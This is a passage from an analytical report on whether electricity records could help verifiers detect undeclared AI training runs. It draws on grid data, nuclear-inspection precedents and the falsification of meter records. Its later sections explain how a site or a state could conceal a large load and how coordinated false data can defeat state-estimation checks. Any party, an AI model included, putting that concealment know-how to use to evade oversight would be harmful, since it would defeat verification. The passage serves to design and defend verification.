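Events like these prompted NERC to issue a Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, on 4 May 2026. In one of the alert's seven "essential actions", NERC asks companies that own transmission lines to install recorders to capture how computing sites behave during disturbances. The recorders should run continuously at low resolution and save high-resolution data when triggered. A transmission company can also ask a site's owner for access to existing recorders there.

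The NERC alert is closer to what a verifier needs than most existing practice, because it calls for a continuous recorder at the computing site and not just on the surrounding network. But NERC leaves the sampling rate, triggers and retention period to be set for each facility, so a "low resolution" recorder may not be fast enough to capture the iteration cadence. The alert directs the data to grid planners, coordinators and reliability bodies and does not mention outside inspectors.

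The alert also doesn't require companies to install anything. They had to acknowledge it by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for not taking the actions it lists. NERC's board adopted its first reliability standards for computing loads on 26 October 2026. These will be mandatory but are not yet enforceable. Wharton's August summary of the drafts mentions connection requirements and data for computer models of the sites, but no recorders. He also reports a draft rule that would require owners and operators to register sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above. At an overhead ratio of 1.2, 50 MW would power roughly 32,000 H100s. The register would include both AI sites and cryptocurrency mines.

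Some utilities have their own reason to measure fast power swings. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, limits oscillations in a site's power at the grid connection to 10 MW at frequencies from 0.1 to 5 Hz and 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. The unsmoothed training power swings of 100,000 H100s, an estimated 24.9 MW, would exceed the lower-frequency limit. To enforce that limit, the utility needs an instrument fast enough to detect training. But the limit also gives data-center operators a legitimate reason to smooth out the swings, which makes training harder for a verifier to detect.

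### Oscillations that engineers traced to data centers

Measurements of real facilities have already shown regular rhythms. The review describes three cases:

| Frequency | Instrument and location | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.40 Hz | Phasor measurement units on Dominion's grid, about a year of data | Changes in computing load |
| 14.7–14.8 Hz | Phasor measurement units on Dominion's grid, an episode of about two hours | Battery-backed power supplies at one data center |
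| 49 and 71 Hz | Meters on the main switchboard and racks of a Meta facility, 2017 | Server power supplies interacting with the facility's electrical network |

The 0.40 Hz oscillation matters most for detecting training. Dominion's engineers noticed power swings after outages and at first took them for a grid stability problem. The long record showed that they came from a computing load that rose and fell every 2.5 seconds. This is real-world evidence that a rhythm in computing can pass through a building's power equipment and appear on the grid, which Kimpson and colleagues could only simulate.

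The frequency is plausible for a training run, but it also matches the cycle of the A100's power controller. Training seems the more likely explanation because the controllers' cycles should largely cancel out at a large site. The review reports no confirmation from the site's owner that the computing was training.

In the case of the 14.7 Hz oscillation, Dominion's data showed a weaker oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz that gradually lost its damping and grew into a steady cycle. The owner then confirmed that the input stage of its battery-backed supplies was responsible. *Dynamic Modeling of Data Center Computing Loads for Power System Studies* (2026) calls the event "rare field evidence" of how data centers and the grid can interact. For a verifier, it is mainly a warning that a data center can produce a strong, regular signal unrelated to the kind of work its chips are doing.

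Most public recordings of computing loads were made further inside the building than the utility meter. Choukse and colleagues used production data to illustrate the power swings that training causes. *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads* (2025) draws on open data from MIT's Supercloud, a shared computing cluster. The inference recordings from that cluster show large, abrupt changes in power, while scheduled jobs raise the load in steps. A verifier should therefore not assume that inference produces a smooth load and training a jagged one. However, a single cluster is much smaller than a commercial AI site, so its swings are less likely to cancel out.

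### Sensors in other people's homes

Utilities and data center operators measure the grid, and so does Whisker Labs, an American company that sells a plug-in sensor called Ting to warn households of electrical fire hazards. According to CleanTechnica, nearly 90 percent of American homes are within half a mile of one of these sensors. They also measure harmonics, which are unwanted components of the voltage at multiples of the grid's frequency. Engineers usually express harmonics as total harmonic distortion, which is their combined strength as a percentage of the main 60 Hz wave. Bloomberg's *Chicago Is Worst Area in the US for ‘Distorted’ Power Supplies* (2024) treats readings above 8 percent as a warning sign for household appliances.

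Bloomberg combined Whisker Labs' readings with a commercial database of data center locations. More than half of the homes with the worst distortion were within 20 miles of significant data center activity. Many data centers and homes are near cities, so this figure means little without knowing what share of all monitored homes are that close.

Utilities disputed the findings. According to heise online's *AI energy hunger*, some said that distortion in their own measurements was within industry standards. ComEd, which serves the Chicago area, later objected that Whisker Labs' metrics were unsubstantiated and not standard in the industry, according to Energy Central's *Illinois ComEd customers may be paying for electrical waste, company says*. A Dominion spokesman, quoted in *AI needs so much power it's making yours worse*, said that most new data centers in Virginia need their own substation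 and transformer, which isolates them from the local circuits that supply homes.

Even if Whisker Labs is right about the distortion, its sensors cannot trace it to one data center. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 1,200 square miles, and in Northern Virginia it could contain dozens of sites. Harmonics are also poor evidence of what a site's chips are computing, because they come from the equipment that converts the power, and many other electronic loads produce them too.

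The problem with frequency sensors is that they pick up events from almost anywhere, because the frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid. It rises when a large load disappears. Networks such as FNET/GridEye, which researchers at the University of Tennessee operate, can record it from ordinary wall outlets without the utility's help. Researchers have also used wide-area monitoring to detect the loss of data center load from its effect on voltage, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*.

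The Virginia events give a rough idea of how large a load must be for frequency alone to reveal it. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz when 1,500 MW of load disconnected in 2024 and at 60.092 Hz when 3,800 MW disconnected in 2026, a rise above 60 Hz of 0.024 to 0.031 Hz per 1,000 MW. A 130 MW site shutting down suddenly would raise the frequency by only 0.003 or 0.004 Hz, which would be hard to distinguish from the grid's ordinary fluctuations. If several hundred megawatts disconnected at once, the sensors might show the time and approximate size of the loss. The verifier would still need local measurements to find out which site caused it.

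### Plateaus that look alike

Records from real sites give a verifier good reason to trust ordinary interval data on when a large load began, ended or left the grid, but much less reason to trust an interpretation of the steady periods in between. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), researchers had a single server answer batches of prompts with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Power rose with the number of prompts up to about 325, then leveled off at 2.8 kW. A site with a large enough backlog of such work could draw nearly constant power for weeks, much as an uninterrupted training run would.

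Cryptocurrency mines can look similar, because their machines repeat the same kind of calculation around the clock. Their behavior during grid faults doesn't reliably set them apart either. Since January 2023, ERCOT has analyzed 32 events in which at least 100 MW of load dropped during a disturbance, and 28 of them involved mines. When two mines in Texas cut their load by 52 and 38 MW after a fault in June 2025, one recovered in five minutes and the other took two hours. Data centers in Virginia have taken from less than a minute to several hours to recover.

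The utility's planning files may help where its meter readings cannot. NERC's alert asks grid planners to find out what each computing site is for, and suggests recording the percentages devoted to AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and traditional computing. It also asks them to review their reliability studies when a site changes purpose, for instance from mining to AI training. These answers are claims by the site's operator, but the operator makes them to get a grid connection and may not be thinking about a future inspection. If the operator told the utility in 2026 that a site was mainly for training, and told the verifier in 2029 that it had only ever run inference, the verifier could ask about the contradiction.

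## Earlier cases in which electricity use exposed undeclared activity

The closest precedents for exposing secret training runs through electricity use come from nuclear intelligence and inspection, because no international agreement yet limits the size of training runs and no inspector has had to expose a secret one. Nuclear analysts have used electricity since the 1950s to measure what governments were hiding, mostly in cases involving uranium enrichment. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent U-235, the isotope used in bombs, and an enrichment plant raises that share. According to IEER (2005), an American research institute, early plants needed so much electricity that the United States chose Tennessee for its wartime gaseous diffusion plant partly because coal and hydroelectric stations there could supply it.

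### A censored photograph of the Soviet grid

In August 1958 the CIA wanted to know how much power three secret sites in the Urals were using. One enriched uranium at Verkh Neyvinsk, another made plutonium at Kyshtym, and the agency did not know the purpose of the third, near Nizhnyaya Tura. The Soviet nuclear cities stood deep in forests and did not appear on maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*. The Soviet government also censored everything published about electricity in the Urals.

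*The Decryption of a Picture*, an article by Lowenhaupt that the CIA kept secret until 1994, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves worked from a magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals grid. Reeves had once controlled Boston's power supply. A large board on the control room wall showed the power stations, the substations and the lines between them, but the censor had covered the names and meters and cropped the picture.

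Reeves identified the stations from their panels. One panel was long enough to have many generators, and its lines matched a Soviet trade journal's diagram of a hydroelectric station near Perm. Two other panels had five and eight dots, the numbers of generators that British visitors had counted at two stations in 1957. He then traced the lines outward from these stations, using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, and pictures from camera balloons that had drifted over the region. One picture showed a gap through the trees wide enough that two lines probably ran side by side. Soviet publications described a 102-mile line from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but when Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway, he arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of the enrichment plant.

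By April 1959 he had estimates for all three sites. In July a U-2 spy plane photographed two of them.

| Site | Estimated power | Result of the U-2 flight |
|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent | Estimate about 10 percent too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent | No check, because of cloud |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Substations as expected; the site made and stored weapons |

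Reeves's result is impressive given that he never saw a meter reading. The check on it is limited, since the CIA compared his estimate with another estimate, which it derived from aerial photographs. Still, the two estimates used different evidence and differed by less than the margin of error Reeves had claimed.

The CIA already knew of or suspected the sites, but he found that all three had large substations with no city nearby to need the power, a sign that would have worked in a search. The electricity did not reveal what Nizhnyaya Tura was for. The estimate also covered only a single moment, and it took another year of work to produce a history of the power supply from 1947 to 1957. A utility's archive would already have contained that history.

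Meanwhile, CIA economists estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted what ordinary customers used, and attributed the rest to the nuclear sites. With this method, a small percentage error in a large total can produce a large percentage error in the remainder. CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later report, put the capacity available there at about 6,500 MW. If stations had generated that much and the nuclear sites had taken 1,000 MW, ordinary customers would have used 5,500 MW. A 10 percent error in that figure would be 550 MW, more than half of the nuclear sites' use. A verifier who searched for a hidden data center in ERCOT's unaccounted-for energy would have the same difficulty.

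### The buried cable at Tarmiya

In the 1980s, Iraq began a secret enrichment program that relied mainly on electromagnetic separation. Machines accelerate charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different places. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and abandoned it, largely because it consumed so much electricity. Davis and Kay, who inspected Iraqi sites after the 1991 Gulf War, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the method suited Iraq because the country had cheap power and large hydroelectric stations that often stood idle.

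The largest separation plant was at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Foreign governments, independent experts and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, had all overlooked the possibility that a country might use this method. During the war, analysts thought Tarmiya might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the site had no security fence, and it had no visible electrical capacity because an underground 30-kilovolt line supplied its power from a substation several kilometers away.

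Davis and Kay describe a main building of about 80 by 120 meters with a transformer building on each side. One transformer building had 64 doors, with a one-megawatt transformer behind each. A 175 MW substation on the site fed the transformers. The Federation of American Scientists mentions only the distant substation and rates it at 150 MW. Iraq told the first inspection team that the site manufactured transformers. The inspectors inferred from the amount of power, the layout of the main building and the other utilities that it was designed for electromagnetic separation.

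A defector also described a huge separation project, and inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying equipment away. Iraq then admitted the program and supplied drawings. The electrical evidence helped to identify the plant, but only after the war had brought inspectors to the site. It had not revealed the plant earlier, partly because Iraq had buried the power line and partly because nobody was looking for a plant of this kind.

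Meter readings would have been weaker evidence than the transformers. When the war began, only 8 of the 70 separators planned for the main building were running. If power use rose in proportion to the number of separators, the building was drawing about a ninth of what it would eventually need. A data center's substation must likewise be ready before most of the chips arrive. A verifier who reads connection agreements and substation plans can therefore learn of a large site before its power use stands out, and can ask why a customer that uses 20 MW has paid for 175 MW.

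Iraq's electricity authorities would probably not have helped a verifier find the plant, because a state electricity body was buying parts for it. Davis and Kay report that the State Electric Establishment ordered large iron cores for the separators from abroad, in a rough form that would not arouse suspicion.

### South Africa's fifteen years of records

South Africa is the closest precedent for a verifier trying to establish what a known site did in the past. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and declared its stock of nuclear material that autumn. The IAEA had to judge whether the declaration was complete. Its inspectors could weigh and measure what South Africa showed them, but they needed to know how much highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent U-235) a dismantled pilot plant had produced since the 1970s.

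An inspector would normally check that the U-235 that entered the plant as natural uranium equals the U-235 in the enriched product and the leftover depleted uranium. But the managers had regarded the depleted uranium as nearly worthless and had not measured it properly. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) reports that about 370 tonnes of it lay in some 600 cylinders, with a U-235 content that had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent. South African officials calculated that this left an uncertainty of 526 kg in the U-235 that the product should contain. Cochran estimated that South Africa had made enough material for 12 simple bombs, each using about 61 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. By that measure, 526 kg of U-235 would be enough for nine bombs, and Cochran's own estimate of the uncertainty, 256 kg, would be enough for four.

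The inspectors therefore asked for the plant's operating records, including its electricity consumption. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), they compared the electricity data with records of which parts of the plant were available, how they were running, and what went in and came out. They ran random checks across the whole set of records and looked closely at periods when production had fluctuated. The records were consistent with one another and with the declared production.

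In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews by the American government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall how they did this. One of them reconstructed 15 years of operations with hand calculators. He says he learned the declared amount only after giving his own estimate of what the plant could reasonably have produced. This order helps guard against finding the answer one expects, and a verifier estimating a data center's computation could follow it. The inspectors also sent samples of the paper to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated them and all reached the same result. Interval data in a database can't be dated this way, so a verifier would need other proof of when a utility recorded them.

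The IAEA lists the electricity data among several records and gives no separate result for them, so their contribution is hard to judge. South Africa supplied them along with the plant's own papers, so they were not third-party evidence, which a utility's archive might be. The plant first produced highly enriched uranium in January 1978 and stopped after an accident in August 1979. South Africa obtained the material for its first two weapons in that period, but the electricity data began only in 1980, so the inspectors had to rely on other records for those months.

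Electricity use alone would also not have shown what the plant was making. According to Cochran's chronology, it ran from April 1980 to July 1981 without yielding any highly enriched uranium, while the concentrations inside it built up. For part of 1986, it made low-enriched fuel for a power station. A meter would presumably have shown the plant running in both periods. The same ambiguity arises when a data center switches its chips from inference to training without changing its load.

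The IAEA reported in September 1992 that it had found no evidence of missing material. On 24 March 1993 (Pabian 1995, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*), President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear weapons. This did not contradict the inspectors, who had checked the quantity of material, because a declaration can accurately state how much a plant produced without explaining why. One inspector says in the PNNL interviews that the agency would have had to raise the matter itself, because South Africa had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could explain. A verifier could apply the same reasoning to a data center that did far more computation than its declared work required.

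All of this depended on records that South Africa was free to destroy. Safeguards agreements required states to keep records for only five years, and many of South Africa's dated from the mid-1970s. The inspectors say it was luck that the records survived.

### How enrichment lost its power signature

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which reflect how much uranium a plant processes and how far it separates the isotopes. The electricity needed per SWU depends heavily on the technology.

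In gaseous diffusion, compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules with U-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, so each barrier raises the U-235 concentration by a tiny amount. The plant has to compress the gas again and again, which uses nearly all its electricity. A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall. It separates much more in one step than a barrier does, and its rotor needs little power to keep turning because it spins in a vacuum.

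Acamedia's *Uranium Enrichment* gives 2,500 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 50 for modern centrifuges. The Italian energy agency ENEA (2007) gives 2,400 to 2,500 for diffusion and 50 to 60 for centrifuges. The table uses 2,500 and 50. Its last column assumes 61 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which takes about 9,800 SWU if the plant leaves as much U-235 in its waste as South Africa's did.

| Method | Energy per SWU | Steady load for 7.5 million SWU a year | Steady load for one simple bomb a year |
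|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,500 kWh | 2,140 MW | 2.8 MW |
| Gas centrifuge | 50 kWh | 43 MW | 56 kW |

The middle column corresponds to a real centrifuge plant at Tricastin, France. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, it opened in 2010 to replace a diffusion plant that had run there since 1978, and it reached a capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year in 2016. At 50 kWh per SWU, it would draw about as much power as a mid-sized data center. Producing the same output by diffusion would take the power of two large nuclear reactors.

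The last column matters more to someone searching a grid. A centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year would draw 56 kW, about the load of a supermarket. Reeves could find the power supply of Verkh Neyvinsk because the site drew around 1,000 MW. Centrifuges would need only 20 MW for the same output, which is well below his 150 MW margin of error. IEER (2004) notes that some enrichment methods are harder to detect than others, which adds to concern about secret programs.

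AI chips are also gradually becoming more efficient. If they continued to improve by 40 percent a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports, the energy needed for a given amount of computation would fall fiftyfold in about 12 years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would then need about 180 MWh, equivalent to a 250 kW load for a month, instead of the 9,130 MWh calculated earlier. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

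The analogy is imperfect, because AI companies have so far used more efficient chips to do more computation, and their sites have grown. The largest sites will probably stay easy to see on the grid. But enforcing a fixed limit on computation would require detecting the smallest run that exceeds it, and the energy that run uses falls every year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computation that a dangerous capability requires, so the limit might also have to fall to keep that capability out of reach.

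### Cryptocurrency mines as lookalikes

Cryptocurrency mines are a closer comparison than enrichment plants, since their steady loads can look like a data center's on a meter. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the US Energy Information Administration's count of 137 American mines, which the agency estimates have a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. Some sites draw up to 500 MW.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a verifier could find sites that are trying to hide, because mining is legal in the United States and a company that wants hundreds of megawatts from a utility can hardly keep its existence secret. The 10,275 MW is also an estimate of capacity, so actual consumption may be lower.

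The count is more useful for showing how much mining an AI site could hide among. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents, the power capacity of these mines could run about 10 million H100-equivalents. A 10 MW AI site would use a thousandth of that capacity, and a company that wanted to conceal one could tell the utility it was a mine. Quarter-hour meter readings, at least, would give no obvious reason to doubt this. An inspector could settle the question in minutes by looking at the machines, since those built for mining cannot train a model. Electricity records could therefore help locate the site, but confirming its use would still require a visit.

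### The size at which a load stops standing out

The number of addresses a verifier would have to visit depends on the size of the site. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's counts for three sizes. The last two columns add how long each site would need for a forbidden run, assuming H100s at 40 percent utilization as in the earlier example.

| H100-equivalents | Steady load | Known data centers at least that large, worldwide | Other customers with similar loads | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
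|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-sized businesses | 10 months | 8 years |

The count at 10 MW is a 70 percent confidence interval from a 2023 study of the industry. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it is probably too low because it misses some Chinese facilities and some that companies run for their own use. They could only place the number of sites above 1 MW between the other two counts, because the study did not count those sites. All the counts cover buildings already labeled as data centers, so they exclude hidden sites.

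A team that inspected one site a day would need less than four years to inspect 1,325 data centers and 82 years to inspect 30,000. At 100 kW, it would also have to consider millions of other businesses.

The ceiling in the agreement determines which row matters. To finish a run of 10^27 FLOP within a year, an operator needs about 80,000 H100s and draws 80 MW, a load few electricity customers have. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes 8 MW, close to the size at which a utility would notice, while 10^25 FLOP takes 800 kW and 10^24 only 80 kW. Searching grid records for undeclared sites could therefore help enforce the highest proposed ceilings, but would help little with the lowest. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s, a load of about 16 kW.

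An operator can also move down the table on purpose by using smaller sites. Wasil and colleagues mention that a state could distribute its computing across several of them. Ten 1 MW sites have as many chips as one 10 MW site, but training across them is harder because the chips have to exchange results over long distances.

### Electricity together with other evidence

In the nuclear cases, electricity was never the only evidence. Reeves also needed balloon photographs, and the Tarmiya inspectors had a defector's account. CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* recounts that Lowenhaupt had long wanted aerial pictures of Soviet plants because they would give information on power and cooling water. In 1949 he helped promote a plan to fly a bomber across the Urals and ditch it in the Barents Sea, but the Secretary of State turned it down.

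Satellites now take such pictures routinely, and Koopmanschap and Barten think the pictures reliably show data centers above 10 MW. A site of that size sheds its heat through cooling towers or large chiller plants, yet its computers can fit into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A 1 MW site needs only air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel roof, and an entire 100 kW site fits into a 12-meter container.

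Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is very few, and they acknowledge that their 10 MW boundary rests on this one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Comparing meter records with overhead photographs can expose a data center that looks ordinary in one of them. The utility may see nothing odd in a 10 MW customer that calls itself a paper mill, but a photograph would show no timber yard. Reeves noticed the same kind of mismatch in substations with no city to serve. A verifier could check every large customer for such a mismatch by dividing its load by its floor area. A data center that draws 10 MW in 2,000 square meters uses 5 kW per square meter, far more than a hospital or a hotel, although a cryptocurrency mine might come close.

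Chip sales provide another limit on undeclared activity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At about 1 kW each, a million chips would draw 1,000 MW, as much as Reeves estimated for Verkh Neyvinsk. No grid operator could overlook that load at one site, but if it were split among a thousand sites, each would draw 1 MW and be hard to tell from a hospital or hotel by its power use.

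Satellite images can be taken without a state's permission, but electricity records require cooperation that Koopmanschap and Barten doubt a hostile state would give. The Urals case shows that an outsider can learn something without cooperation, since Reeves had none. But a 15 percent margin of error on 1,000 MW is enough to power fifteen data centers with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. His method could measure a very large facility that the CIA already knew about, but it would have missed every AI site in the table.

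## Whether a state could falsify the records

The Soviet government tried to keep its electricity figures from the CIA. A state that has signed an agreement on AI might instead have to hand its figures over, but it could alter them first. Falsifying them would be harder if many organizations held figures that had to match and the state could command few of those organizations.

### Who would have to take part

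An operator acting alone has the least ability to falsify the records. It controls only its own side of the connection and has no access to the utility's database, so the most it can do is tamper with metering equipment on its premises. Utilities treat this as theft and look for it because they lose money. A 130 MW load uses about 1.14 million MWh in a year, worth $68 million at an assumed price of $60 per MWh. The operator would probably do better to generate some of its own power, which lowers the meter reading without falsifying anything.

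A utility that helps the operator can change the meter's settings, the test reports and its own archive, but not the power stations' records or, in Texas, the copies that ERCOT and the retailer hold. Other customers would pay for the missing energy, because ERCOT spreads unaccounted-for energy among them, but they would hardly notice. Customers in the region used more than 488 million MWh in 2025, according to ERCOT (2026), and $68 million spread over that total comes to 14 cents per MWh.

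A host state that controls the utility, the grid operator and the regulator can have all of these records changed together. This control depends partly on ownership. Dominion, the utility in the Virginia events, is a listed company with private shareholders and outside auditors, and a state commission regulates its rates. The Chinese state wholly owns the State Grid Corporation of China, which supplies more than 1.1 billion people, and the central government manages it directly. The Chinese government could therefore order a false reading through a single chain of command, while the US government would have to involve a company whose managers answer to shareholders, and probably a grid operator and a state regulator as well.

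The contrast is weaker than it looks. American securities law requires listed companies to keep accurate books, but it exempts anyone acting on a written national-security directive that the head of a federal agency issues under the president's authority. The exemption covers financial accounts, not meter readings, but Congress evidently foresaw that a private company might have to keep a government secret in its books. Some American power suppliers are also public bodies. The Tennessee Valley Authority is a federal corporation, and the president nominates its directors. Its power reaches xAI's first Memphis site through the city's utility.

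ERCOT is a not-for-profit company that describes itself as independent, though under a 2021 law a committee appointed by three Texas politicians chooses most of its directors. It is independent of data center operators and largely independent of the federal government, but much less independent of the Texas government.

The table shows which checks survive against each opponent.

| Check | Operator alone | Operator and utility | Host state |
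|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and meter tests | Strong | Weak, since the utility keeps them | Weak |
| Substation balance | Strong | Weak if the utility owns every meter | Weak |
| Grid operator's records | Strong | Useful | Weak |
| Power stations' output | Strong | Useful | Weak if the state controls the stations |
| Neighbouring countries' readings | Too coarse to be needed | Coarse | Coarse but independent |
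| Copy lodged abroad at the time | Strong | Strong against later changes | Strong against later changes |

Private ownership means more people outside the government would have to keep the secret. Whistleblower programs, one of the verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe, need relatively little preparation, and their effectiveness depends on the number of accomplices and how loyal they stay. Falsifying the record of one data center might take only a few engineers in a state monopoly, but in Texas it could involve staff at four or five organizations, some of which compete with each other.

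### Meter, database and published total

A record can be false at the meter, in a database, or in a published total, and different checks apply to each.

The usual ways to falsify a reading at the meter are to set a wrong scaling factor or to route power around the metering point. A seal shows whether someone opened the housing, and a test shows whether the meter was accurate on the day of the test. For the meters it polls, ERCOT has a notification form for access to the installation and a procedure for documenting work done there. A verifier could compare that paperwork with the meter's event log and ask for an explanation of any entry without a matching form. Under ERCOT's *Section 11* (2024), ERCOT's system also compares the meter's device identifier with a master file each time it connects. This would catch a careless substitution, but the identifier is not secret, so a match does not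 prove that the meter is the original one.

A backup meter is good for detecting faults in the main meter, but it does little to expose a dishonest utility, which installs and programs both. If the two meters use the same instrument transformers, any error in the transformers affects both readings.

Databases are easier to alter than meters because nobody has to visit the site. As with customers' readings, the main protection is that other organizations have copies. ERCOT makes a power station's interval data and control-room readings available to its owner, its market representative, the wires company and the retailer. If ERCOT edits figures it has already given the wires company, it has to send the new ones by noon of the tenth business day after the edit. A false generation record would therefore conflict with several older files unless the organizations holding them changed them too.

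ERCOT also tracks large customers separately. In an operational overview, ERCOT (2026) adds up the highest consumption it observed for each large load it has approved to connect. The sum for January 2026 was 3,349 MW, out of 8,787 MW approved. If a site had a monthly peak of 156 MW in this series but averaged 20 MW in its billing data, there might be an innocent explanation, but a verifier could ask for it. A site with approval for 150 MW and a recorded load near zero would be less suspicious because it would look like many others, with 62 percent of approved capacity apparently unused.

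Published totals are the furthest from any one site. A country's consumption has to satisfy

consumption + losses = generation + imports − exports

and neighbouring countries meter the imports and exports at their own ends of the lines. This can matter for a small country. One that averages 3,000 MW and imports 2,000 MW of it generates only 1,000 MW at home. If it left a 130 MW data center out of its consumption, it would also have to understate its generation by 13 percent, because it could not change the import figures. For China, where official consumption was about 9.85 trillion kWh in 2024, the same data center would be about 0.01 percent of the total.

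Fuel use is another check on generation. At 40 percent efficiency, supplying 130 MW for a year takes about 430,000 tonnes of ordinary power-station coal. But a 2,000 MW station running at full output burns 15 times as much, so a state could attribute the extra coal to slightly lower efficiency at the station. The outside frequency sensors described earlier can only confirm that a very large load dropped off suddenly. They can't measure how much a site consumed over a year.

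### Readings that have to agree

Control rooms combine their readings using state estimation. A grid has more instruments than it strictly needs, and the readings have to obey physical laws. The power that enters a junction must leave it, apart from losses, and the flow along a line depends on the voltages at its two ends. The software finds the state of the grid that best fits all the readings, then calculates how far each reading is from that fit, which is called the residual. Small residuals are normal because no instrument is perfect, but a large one suggests a bad reading.

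A junction with three meters is enough to show how this works. One line brings power in, one cable takes it to a data center and another to a town. Losses are negligible, and each meter is typically off by about 1 MW. The software adjusts the three readings as little as possible until the incoming power equals the outgoing power, and then calculates

J = Σ [(reading − estimate) / typical error]²

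| Meter | Honest reading | Reading with one false value | Estimate from the false set | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 181 MW | 181 MW | 147.3 MW | 33.7 MW |
| Data center | 130 MW | 30 MW | 63.7 MW | −33.7 MW |
| Town | 50 MW | 50 MW | 83.7 MW | −33.7 MW |

The unaltered readings have a mismatch of 1 MW, which gives a J of 0.33. The false reading raises J to about 3,400, far above the alarm threshold of 6.6, which chance errors would exceed only about once in 100 times. That threshold corresponds to a mismatch of about 4.5 MW, so a falsification that produced a smaller mismatch would usually go undetected.

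The alarm does not show which meter is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size. A second meter on the data center's cable would help identify it. If the second meter reads 130 MW, the false reading has a residual of about 60 MW, compared with 40 MW for the second meter and 20 MW for each of the others. Real grids have thousands of overlapping readings like these, which engineers use every day to find broken instruments.

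Unlike the errors from broken instruments, though, deliberately falsified readings can be coordinated. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2009), Liu, Ning and Reiter proved that the test can fail completely against someone who knows the grid's layout and controls enough of its meters. If the false readings together describe a different state that the grid could physically be in, the residuals are no larger than before. Their proof uses a simplified linear model of the grid, and they tested the attack in simulations of standard networks with up to 300 nodes.

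Falsifying the records is hard for a hacker, who has to know how the grid is connected and reach many meters, some inside guarded substations. A host state that owns the grid already has the grid diagrams and access to the meters.

Bobba and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, showed that a defender can protect only some of the meters, as long as their readings alone could determine the state of the grid. The example has two unknowns, the data center's load and the town's, so two protected meters are enough. Kim and Poor (2011), in *Strategic Protection Against Data Injection Attacks on Power Grids*, developed ways to choose which meters to protect and where to put phasor measurement units.

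These defences assume that the utility is the defender. If the utility or the state is the suspect, the verifier has to protect the meters, which could mean thousands of devices for a whole country. For one declared site it might mean only a few, and a single trusted meter on each of the site's connections would measure its load without state estimation. A verifier with only old records has no protected meters. State estimation can still help if the utility falsified its billing data but forgot to falsify the control room's, which could happen because the two systems have separate purposes and often separate staff.

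### Concealing 130 MW

The false figure in the example is detectable because the meter next to it still shows the true flow. If someone falsifies that reading too, it won't match the next meter up the line, and so on until the false figures reach a power station or a border. How visible the gap is depends on where the verifier draws the boundary.

The substation in the example receives 181 MW. If the data center's meter is missing from the records, the customers account for only 50 MW, leaving 72 percent of the power unaccounted for. No transformer loses that much, so the verifier would need no statistics and hardly any engineering to see that something is wrong.

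A single utility's total provides less clear evidence. Assume that an average of 5,000 MW enters its network and that 5 percent, or 250 MW, is lost in lines and transformers. With the data center hidden, the apparent losses rise to 380 MW, or 7.6 percent. A jump that large from one year to the next would be odd, and an auditor might well ask about it. But the utility could blame hot weather, heavily loaded lines or theft by others. If the site opened in stages and was missing from the records from the start, there might be no jump.

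Customers across ERCOT used 488 million MWh in 2025, an average of about 55,700 MW. The hidden site would be 0.23 percent of that. According to ERCOT, consumption grew by 5.7 percent in 2025, or roughly 26 million MWh, so the site's annual use would equal about 16 days of that growth.

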